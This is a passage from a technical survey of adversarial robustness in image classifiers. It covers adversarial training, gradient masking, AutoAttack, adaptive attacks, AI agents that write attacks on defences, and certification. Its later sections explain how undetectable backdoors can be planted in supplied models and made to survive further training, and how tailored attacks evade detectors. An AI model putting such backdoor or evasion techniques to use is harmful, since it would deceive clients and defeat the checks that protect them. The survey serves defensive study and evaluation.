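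To prevent collapse, Pan runs ten PGD steps on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method, a one-step attack with added penalties, collapsed in half of its runs without this check and in none of four runs with it. In one run, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points but 7.9% with a threshold of 10, because the reset came one epoch later and the average had already deteriorated. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

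In another of Pan's runs, the network kept a high accuracy under PGD on the held-out images even though it had lost its robustness on the test images. This is a more serious problem for a developer who plans to train, test and release, because the test on held-out images, which was used to choose the model, also did not detect the failure.

### What additional steps buy

Comparisons between published training methods are often unfair because the methods use different networks, schedules and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same medium-sized network for 100 epochs with more than twenty methods, three times each, without additional data. From each run they kept the version that did best against a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images. Two of the strongest one-step methods are LIET, which removes label information during training, and NuAT, which penalises differences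 between the outputs for original and altered images.

| Training method | Under 50 PGD steps | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| LIET, one step | 56.0% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT, one step | 54.6% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| Multi-step PGD | 46.3% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

Pan and Yao write that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the one-step methods surpass PGD training only when it doesn't use averaged weights. They use averaging themselves, so PGD training with averaged weights (the last row) is the fairer comparison. The best of them come within half a point of it in about 40% of the training time. Averaging the weights improved PGD training by six points and added about 1% to its training time. That improvement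 is larger than the difference between LIET and averaged PGD.

The order of the methods depends on the attack used to test them. Under 50 PGD steps, LIET ranks first, followed by NuAT and then averaged PGD. Under AutoAttack, the order is reversed. If a test attack misses more errors in one network than in another, the less robust network can rank first. The differences in the AutoAttack column are not much larger than the variation between runs, so a still stronger attack could change the order again.

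An average over several runs can also hide a collapse in one of them. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50 PGD steps and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where its standard deviation was 25 points. These figures could reflect two sound runs and a third with about 37% accuracy under PGD but only about 3% under AutoAttack.

One-step methods are less dependable on harder tasks. In the results that Pan reproduces from this benchmark, NuAT kept 14.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, while averaged PGD kept 26.9% and LIET kept 26.6%. Larger perturbations also widen the gap. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at 16/255, the one-step method with a random start reached 22.2% accuracy under PGD, even with early stopping, compared with 30.7% for training with ten PGD steps.

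At 8/255, training with more than a handful of attack steps adds little robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps in 2017, and RobustBench now lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.0%. Wong and colleagues' seven-step network reached 50.7% and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step network reached 50.5%, under the same kind of test and with the same architecture, so the three extra steps made no visible difference.

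The timing of the stronger attack also matters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. They used small versions of the images for 200 epochs and then full-size versions for 20. With one, two and three PGD steps in the long first stage, accuracy under a twenty-step attack was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%. Three steps took twice as much compute in that stage as one step but didn't improve accuracy. In the short second stage, going from one step to two raised accuracy from 50.6% to 52.3%, and a third step raised it to 52.5%. A developer with limited compute would do best to save the stronger attack for the end of training.

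Network size can matter more than the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD sometimes learned to give the same answer for every image, even though the same network could classify well after ordinary training. Wider networks trained against the same attacker could fit the attacked images and became more robust.

### Too little data

A network can be robust on its training images and fail on new ones even if the training attacker always finds the strongest attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. The proof covers a simple kind of data for which the strongest attack has an exact formula.

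Suppose each input has 3,072 coordinates, and each coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, plus random noise with standard deviation 4. The attacker may change each coordinate by 0.5. A learner averages its training inputs, after flipping the signs of those labelled −1, and uses the result as the weights w of a linear score:

```
score of a clean positive input, on average   =  w_1 + ... + w_3072
largest reduction the attacker can cause      =  0.5 · (|w_1| + ... + |w_3072|)
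```

With a single training example, the average score is about 3,070 and its standard deviation about 910, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one clean input in a thousand. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 10,100. The attacker can lower the score by half that sum, about 5,050, which makes the classifier fail on about 98% of inputs. With 100 examples, most of the noise in the weights averages out. The attacker can lower the score by only about 1,540, which leaves the average score more than six standard deviations above zero.

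Schmidt and colleagues showed that, at a suitable noise level, a single example is enough for ordinary learning in any number of dimensions, while the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions. This lower bound holds for every learning method, so using a stronger attacker in training cannot make up for missing data.

In deep networks, the gap between training and test robustness often widens during training, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described as robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. The decline is gradual, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out, whereas catastrophic overfitting is sudden. Catastrophic overfitting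 happens because the training attack stops finding errors that exist on the training images. In robust overfitting, the attack may still find these errors, but correcting them no longer helps on new images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. It improved PGD training by about four points in the experiment by Robey and colleagues. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping roughly matched the gains from almost all the improvements to the training algorithm that others had published since PGD training. Their network scores 53.4% on RobustBench. TRADES, a well-known alternative that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack, scores 53.1% with a narrower network.

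Adding training data helps much more. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues reached 57.1% with the CIFAR-10 training images alone and 65.9% with additional images, using the same architecture, according to the leaderboard in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The additional images can also be generated. On RobustBench, an 18-layer network from that paper, trained with 100 million generated images, reaches 58.5%, which is higher than the 57.1% Gowal and colleagues' far larger network reached without extra data.

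In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They varied the share of generated images but kept the training attacker at ten steps, then tested the network with forty PGD steps.

| Share of generated images in training | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
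|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The 17-point gain is far larger than any gain from extra attack steps in the experiments above. Part of it probably comes from avoiding overfitting, because Wu and colleagues kept the final version of each network, which puts the network trained only on real images at a disadvantage. Pan and Yao warn that very large generated datasets can blur the boundary between training and test data and make robustness look better than it is.

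### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few training examples, adversarial training can produce a less accurate model than ordinary training, even under attack. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this for linear classifiers in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. Their data have one informative coordinate and many that contain only noise, and the attacker changes the informative one.

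Suppose the informative coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, and the attacker may move it by 0.5. There are 10,000 noise coordinates, each with standard deviation 0.2, and only 100 training examples, so a classifier can fit all the training labels from noise alone, with a margin of about 2. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the largest total margin, which weights the informative coordinate and the noise in proportion to the margin each provides.

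```
                                  ordinary training    adversarial training
weight on informative coordinate          1                    0.5
weight on noise direction                 2                    2
score under attack, on average            0.5                  0.25
standard deviation of the score           0.4                  0.4
errors under attack                       11%                  27%
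```

During adversarial training, the attack halves the margin from the informative coordinate, so the classifier relies more on noise, which is useless on new inputs. This happens even though the attacker is perfect and a classifier that ignored the noise would make no errors. More training examples remove the problem, because the noise then fits the labels less well and gets less weight.

Clarysse and colleagues also observed the effect on image datasets, using visible attacks that remove information about the class, such as masks over part of the picture. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training clearly helps against attacks that slightly change every pixel. A developer with little data and a more targeted threat model should also train an ordinary model and compare it with the adversarially trained one under attack.

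### The highest robust accuracies so far

MeanSparse achieved the 75.28% reported in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench. It adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model, and an attack adapted to this operation reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues on which MeanSparse builds has a slightly higher accuracy of 73.71% and now ranks first. The survey's entries date from 2018 to 2024 and do not include the result of Wu and colleagues, whose largest transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack.

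| Model | Test | Training data | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 300 million generated images | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images | 74.97% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | More than a billion captioned web images | 71.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations for their network. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch contains 50,000 images, this takes about 43 hours at their reported speed on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. A smaller transformer already reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs, and training it three times as long added 1.2 percentage points.

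The ImageNet network has a billion parameters, compared with at most about 200 million in earlier work, and it improved the previous record by 11.4 points. By default, Wang, Li and colleagues train mostly with a one-step attack and use three steps at the end. Increasing scale therefore produced a large gain without a strong training attacker. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable because the ImageNet attacker may change each pixel value only half as much.

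To estimate how far scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, always with ten attack steps. They fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of the form

```
loss  =  A / N^α  +  B / D^β  +  E
```

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other terms are constants that they estimated, with B and E depending on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The fit predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. That is also their estimate of human accuracy on these images, since some attacked images no longer match their labels. Getting there with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times more than their largest run used. The forecast extends far beyond the data and assumes the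 same training method throughout, so a better method could change it.

### Attacks that training did not include

These networks were all tested on the same perturbation set they were trained on, so their accuracies are weak evidence of robustness to other changes. Even a larger change of the same kind can defeat a model. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

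Robustness carries over in part to differently shaped perturbation sets. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their ImageNet models only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. They then tested the models against attacks that limit either the Euclidean length of the change or the sum of the absolute changes. Their best model exceeded earlier models with the same kind of training by about 14 points on the first test and 13 on the second. The benefit of larger scale was therefore not specific to the training attack.

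Withstanding many kinds of attack at once is much harder. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on their benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which uses nine attacks at twenty strengths each. When only the worst attack on each input counted, accuracy was below that of random guessing. This result depends on the strengths in the benchmark, because no classifier can withstand arbitrarily large changes. But it shows that a high rank on a leaderboard for one perturbation set is not evidence of general robustness.

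The bound by Dai and colleagues from 2022, described earlier, limits the loss under an unforeseen attack by how far the network's internal features can move. Their later work on continual robust training, from 2025, deals with a developer who learns of new attacks one after another and retrains each time. *Auto-ART* describes its main element as a penalty on movements of the logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. A short calculation shows why such a penalty can help. If the logits move by a Euclidean distance r, cross-entropy changes by at most √2·r. For two altered versions of the same input, z_A from a known attack and z_B from a new one,

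```
loss at z_B  ≤  loss at z_A  +  √2 · (distance between their logits)
```

If the network's logits under the new attack are within 0.1 of its logits under the old one, the new attack can raise the loss by at most about 0.14. The distance between these logits is at most the sum of their distances from the logits of the unaltered input, so a network whose logits hardly move under either attack has nearly the same loss under both. The developer can measure the distance for existing attacks, and the penalty can then help the network stay robust to old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. The distance is unknown for attacks that have not yet been invented.

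## Attacking finished models: what a failed attack shows

Every robust accuracy in the previous section was measured by attacking a finished network, so it depended on the attack as well as the network. A developer about to release a model will have run such attacks too, and they will have failed on many inputs. Those failures support a precise claim about the attack program the developer ran. It is harder to tell whether they support any claim about other attackers, and most of the evidence on that question comes from researchers who attacked one another's published defences.

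### The held-out test

Suppose a developer fixes the model and the attack program, draws n fresh labelled inputs and attacks each once. If the attack error is p, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn), as in the proof for imperfect attackers. This bound equals 5% when p is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. So if no attack succeeds, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the attack error is at most 3/n. The 300 failed attacks in the earlier example therefore bound the attack error at 1%, and 3,000 would bound it at 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

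This calculation assumes nothing about the network or its training, whereas the learning theorem for imperfect attackers requires a finite Littlestone dimension and a robust predictor in the class. But the calculation does require inputs that had no influence on the model. If the developer used the same 3,000 inputs to choose among 1,000 saved versions, a union bound over the versions weakens the bound from 0.1% to about 0.33%. If the developer used them to repair the model, the calculation gives no bound. The CIFAR-10 test images may not be independent of the model, because researchers have compared methods on the same 10,000 images for years, which favours methods that happen to suit those images.

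When some attacks succeed, the measured failure rate has the usual margin of error. The best CIFAR-10 models fail on about 26% of the test images under attack, give or take 0.9 points. Smaller tests have much wider margins. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a defence that cleans up images before an AI agent acts on them, and reports 87.5% accuracy under attack on 60 inputs, with an interval from 79% to 94%. The attacker in that test did not know about the defence. The paper warns that someone who learns which clean-up step the agent applies can attack through it. Repeating the original test on 6,000 inputs would narrow the interval, but it would not show how well the defence works against this better-informed attacker.

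### Gradient masking

A gradient attack may fail because the model classifies every input in the perturbation set correctly, or because the gradient does not lead the attack to the inputs the model misclassifies. Researchers call the second case gradient masking.

An attack can fail on the two-coordinate model from the first section even when a successful perturbation exists. The model computes 2·x1 − x2 on the input (0.5, 0.4), and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.25. Suppose the developer rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before computing the score. The score is then constant on small squares and jumps between them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. PGD starts at the unaltered input, computes a gradient of zero and never moves, so the attack fails. But the corner (0.25, 0.65) is still in the perturbation set, and its score is still −0.15 because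 rounding doesn't change it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use the slope of the original model and reach the corner in three steps, as before.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found failures of this kind among nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued, without proof, that the defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on broken gradients. Some processed the picture with a step that, much like rounding, has no useful gradient. Others made random changes to the picture or the network, so a gradient computed once was unreliable. Others put the picture through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

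Athalye and colleagues used fairly simple remedies. Where a step had no useful gradient, they substituted the gradient of a similar smooth function, and where the defence acted at random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under the threat models their designers had chosen, and the seventh kept 55%. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47%, which was consistent with its designers' claims.

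Extreme confidence also masks gradients. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, because the highest score stays the highest. But it makes the probability of the predicted class 1 to within rounding error, so the cross-entropy is flat and the computed gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which also changes no answers, made the same attack far more effective.

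Attacks on text can fail for the same reason. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative was right on 89.0% of unaltered reviews but only 20.4% after a word-replacement attack. Sharpening the model's confidence, with no other change, raised accuracy under attack to 59.3%, compared with 26.7% for adversarial training with PGD. An attack that chooses replacement words by how they change the model's probability gets little guidance when that probability hardly moves.

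A training method can produce this illusion by accident. A text version of the method by Latorre and colleagues scored 61.1% under the same attack. The study traced the high score to a step that rescales gradients during training and leaves the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Most of the apparent gain disappeared once the attacker reset the confidence to a normal level. A developer can also reset it before testing, with almost no extra effort.

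### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five observations that suggest masked gradients. Each one contradicts something that ought to hold if the attack were working properly.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one | More steps should help, so the longer search has probably got stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | The white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows, and more |
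| With no limit on the changes, some answers stay correct | An unlimited attacker could replace the whole picture |
| Random sampling finds errors where a gradient attack finds none | A guided search should do at least as well as guessing |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |

The rounded two-coordinate model shows the fourth sign. Its misclassified region covers 3.25% of the square, so a hundred random guesses have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, while PGD started from the unaltered input finds none. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, random guesses would probably find nothing either, so the sign would be absent even though the gradient was just as useless.

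The main weakness of the list is that it may not cover every case of masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned about this, but others came to treat the list as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise into a network. A model that shows any of the signs needs a better attack, but so may a model that shows none.

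### Four attacks instead of one

Badly chosen attack settings and reliance on a single attack are common sources of error, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove both. It has no settings to tune, and it counts the model as failing on an input if any of its four attacks succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and return to the best point found so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises a new loss that rescaling the scores cannot flatten:

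```
DLR  =  − (correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)
```

If a model gives the correct class a score of 5 and two wrong classes scores of 3 and 1, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is the same value. DLR is positive only when the model is wrong, as is the margin that Robey and colleagues later used. AutoAttack applies a variant of DLR to nine wrong classes in turn.

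The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, not gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the combination on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The remaining model differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts. Of nine randomized models they also tested, seven scored more than 10 points below their reported accuracy. The table gives the accuracy that remains under attack for five CIFAR-10 networks, with changes of about 8/255.

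| Network | As reported | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 58% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
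| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

On the first two networks, which use PGD training, the gradient attacks give roughly similar results, and the reported figures were only a few points too high. On the other three, at least one attack fails almost completely. PGD on cross-entropy leaves the last network with 89.5% accuracy, although other attacks reduce it to zero. Across all 49 models, DLR was the most consistent single attack, always less than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

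The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy over 43 networks was 54.8% under the best ordinary version of PGD and 54.0% under the self-adjusting version. Switching the self-adjusting version to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the two further points that MeanSparse lost to an adapted attack support their view. Liang and colleagues found that different combinations of search method and loss change the image in visibly different ways. They recommend pooling the results, since an input that survives one pattern of change may fail under another.

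They also criticise reporting accuracy at a single ε, and prefer to estimate the smallest harmful change for each input. Suppose two networks both keep 50% accuracy at 8/255. For the images that survive the attack, the smallest harmful change found so far is typically 9/255 for one network and 16/255 for the other. These distances are upper limits, because a better search may find a smaller change. It would take a much smaller improvement in the search to lower the first network's accuracy at 8/255 than to lower the second's.

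### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Few defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had made published claims reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reduced each one's accuracy to well below the reported level. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

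The network by Xiao and colleagues in the table above comes from one of the thirteen. Their design keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero to make the gradient useless. The paper reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss around individual images had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of a tenth of a percent, so a gradient at one point describes only the stretch it lies on. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a network of this design at 18.5%. The two tests may have used different versions of the network, but a fixed set of attacks evidently missed many errors that a tailored attack could find.

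Ordinary adversarial training alone would have left the network with robustness far above 0.16%. Adding the defence made things worse because it also made the attack used in training fail, so training never corrected the errors that a better attack could find. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training. Perhaps the paper's most practical finding for developers is that an added component that makes attacks fail can undo the training it was supposed to reinforce.

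Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect altered images. It adds random noise to the input and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much, on the assumption that altered images are less stable than ordinary ones. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. It detects images made by PGD because the model tends to be abnormally confident on them, and images made by attacks that seek the smallest change because noise easily pushes them back across the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and none after a further adjustment for noise. It had relied on features of existing attacks that a new attack need not share.

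The attack error of a randomised model depends on how many attempts the threat model allows. One of the thirteen classifiers draws random numbers each time it runs, and it mislabelled some unaltered test images on 5% to 10% of runs. Anyone allowed to submit one of these images repeatedly can get it mislabelled without an attack program. At 5% per run, the chance of at least one error is 64% in twenty attempts and 95% in sixty. A test that submits each input once measures the error for a single attempt only.

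Tramèr and colleagues mostly used well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The designers had not made the effort needed to work out how each defence could fail. Because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences for variety, the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. It is still strong evidence that an adaptive evaluation by a defence's designers is not enough, since almost all of the original papers contained one.

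### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This is still true of a fixed program like AutoAttack, but an AI agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents attack defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image. It succeeds if accuracy under attack falls below half the accuracy on unaltered images.

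In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 11 of the 51 research implementations. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report the following success rates in the final version, from July.

| Agent | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| All agents together | 37% | 87% |

A successful attack in this benchmark does not always refute the original claim. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.0% under AutoAttack, so it would avoid counting as broken by half a point. A slightly weaker network would count as broken even if its designers had reported its robustness honestly. Some implementations were also simplified or poorly tuned, and the benchmark's designers say that a success is not a definitive break.

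The failures are even weaker evidence of robustness. In the March version, half of the best agent's 40 failures came before any attack began, because the agent could not get the defence running in a usable form. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library. They kept calling functions that this version lacks, a problem an attacker could avoid by rewriting the old code.

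The attacks cost between 51 cents and $3.74 per defence. Agents have become much more capable since mid-2025, so the 37% is best read as the minimum a developer should expect now.

Adversarial training has withstood later attacks better than almost any other defence. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that failed under later analysis, whereas AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues by only about three points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says that it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, does not carry over to other threat models, and scales poorly with model size. The last limit is hard to reconcile with the billion-parameter ImageNet network described earlier, although few developers could afford to train one. Researchers have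 tried for years to do much better than AutoAttack and failed, which is good reason to believe that PGD-trained networks are about as robust as their scores suggest. This evidence is empirical, so a new type of attack could overturn that conclusion.

### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test can determine whether a model is robust, even with full access to its weights.

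Their example is a bank that pays an outside supplier to train a model that decides loan applications. The bank can check the delivered model's accuracy on held-out cases, but a dishonest supplier can build in a backdoor and keep a secret key to it. With the key, the supplier can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, and might sell this service to applicants.

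The theorems compare an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which procedure produced a given model. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The guarantee Goldwasser and colleagues can prove depends on what the algorithm has access to.

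| What the tester may use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units, where only the output layer learns | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding certain hidden patterns in random data is hard |

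A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several encryption schemes rely on this being hard. If any of these assumptions is false, the corresponding theorem does not apply.

Suppose an honest training procedure always produced classifiers with a robust risk of zero, and suppose the tiny changes that the key allows lie within the perturbation set. The dishonest version would then produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, so their robust risk would be 1. No efficient test could tell the two kinds of classifier apart. Even if every attack the client had the computing power to run failed, the client would not know which kind it had.

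The same reasoning limits certification. An efficient program that never approves a non-robust model must reject every backdoored model of this kind. If it approved honest models with any noticeable frequency, it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So for training procedures that the theorem covers, the program must reject practically every honest model as well.

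The full-access theorems cover only networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks in which gradient descent trains every layer. For those networks, they prove only that the backdoor is undetectable to a tester who sees just the network's answers. Someone who read the weights might notice the parts added to create it.

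The threat also requires a dishonest supplier. A developer who trains a model in-house need not worry about a planted key, but one who rents a training service or builds on somebody else's network is in the bank's position. Checking that the supplier ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data would not be enough, because in the full-access results the supplier follows the procedure and tampers only with the random numbers.

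### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since a client may be unable to detect a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to make one harmless without detecting it. One way is for the supplier to prove cryptographically that it carried out the agreed computation, using random numbers that the client supplies or that several independent parties generate together. This stops the supplier from tampering with the training, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only clients who know which procedure to ask for, which excludes those who are paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computing power.

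A client could also train the delivered model a little further, hoping the new updates will disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can defeat this. Any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever loss the client uses. Their query-only backdoors can survive further training in this way, but the researchers leave open how far their full-access backdoors could.

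The most promising remedy works while the model is in use. The client adds different random noise to many copies of each input, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. Two inputs that differ by much less than the typical size of the noise then get nearly the same average, even if the supplier built the model maliciously. A backdoor that depends on very small changes therefore stops working, even if the client never detects it.

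This lowers the model's accuracy, because averaging blurs its answers. The loss is small only if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next, though the client can measure it on held-out data. The protection also covers only changes up to a certain size. A supplier who knows how much noise the client will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or changes of a different shape. In the worst case, the client would need to add so much noise that the model became useless even on unaltered inputs.

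### Attackers with limited computing power

Robust risk counts every misclassified member of U(x), including those that no one could feasibly find. A developer might settle for a weaker guarantee, that no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power succeeds often. This guarantee would cover attacks that do not exist yet, which a test against a specific attack program cannot do, and it would allow errors that such attackers cannot find.

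Such models can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues recount that Garg, Jha and colleagues had already used digital signatures to construct classifiers that are robust in this computational sense. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a classifier can have errors that only someone with a valid signature could trigger.

If the honest procedure produces perfectly robust classifiers, then in the query-only construction every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example, but nobody without the key can efficiently find one for any input, even after seeing other people's altered inputs. The robust risk is therefore 1, while the attack error of every efficient attacker without the key is practically zero. The model is dangerous for the bank because its supplier holds the key. If the supplier had destroyed the key, the same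 model would be safe against any attacker with realistic resources, but measuring its robust risk would not reveal this, because the risk would still be 1. The full-access backdoors lack this protection, because anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can alter any other input in the same way.

Nobody has proved that a network trained with PGD is computationally robust. The NP-completeness of the attacker's problem is not enough, because it concerns the hardest combinations of network and input, whereas computational robustness requires the search for errors to be hard on nearly every input to the released network. Known proofs of that sort start from a cryptographic problem deliberately built into the model, and ordinary training builds in nothing comparable. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied also seemed hard to attack, until attacks with a better loss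 or a better search found their errors.

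## Proofs of robustness that use no attacker

A certificate is a proof, calculated from the network's weights, that the model gives the correct answer at every point of U(x). It therefore rules out errors that an attack could miss. A program called a verifier looks for this proof without having to try altered inputs. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs that hold everywhere in U(x), then checks whether the answer would still be correct at the worst values within those bounds.

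Verifiers usually have to make these limits too wide, so they fail to certify some inputs that are in fact safe. Attackers make the opposite mistake and miss some inputs that are in fact vulnerable. On any set of test inputs, therefore,

```
certified accuracy  ≤  true robust accuracy  ≤  empirical robust accuracy
```

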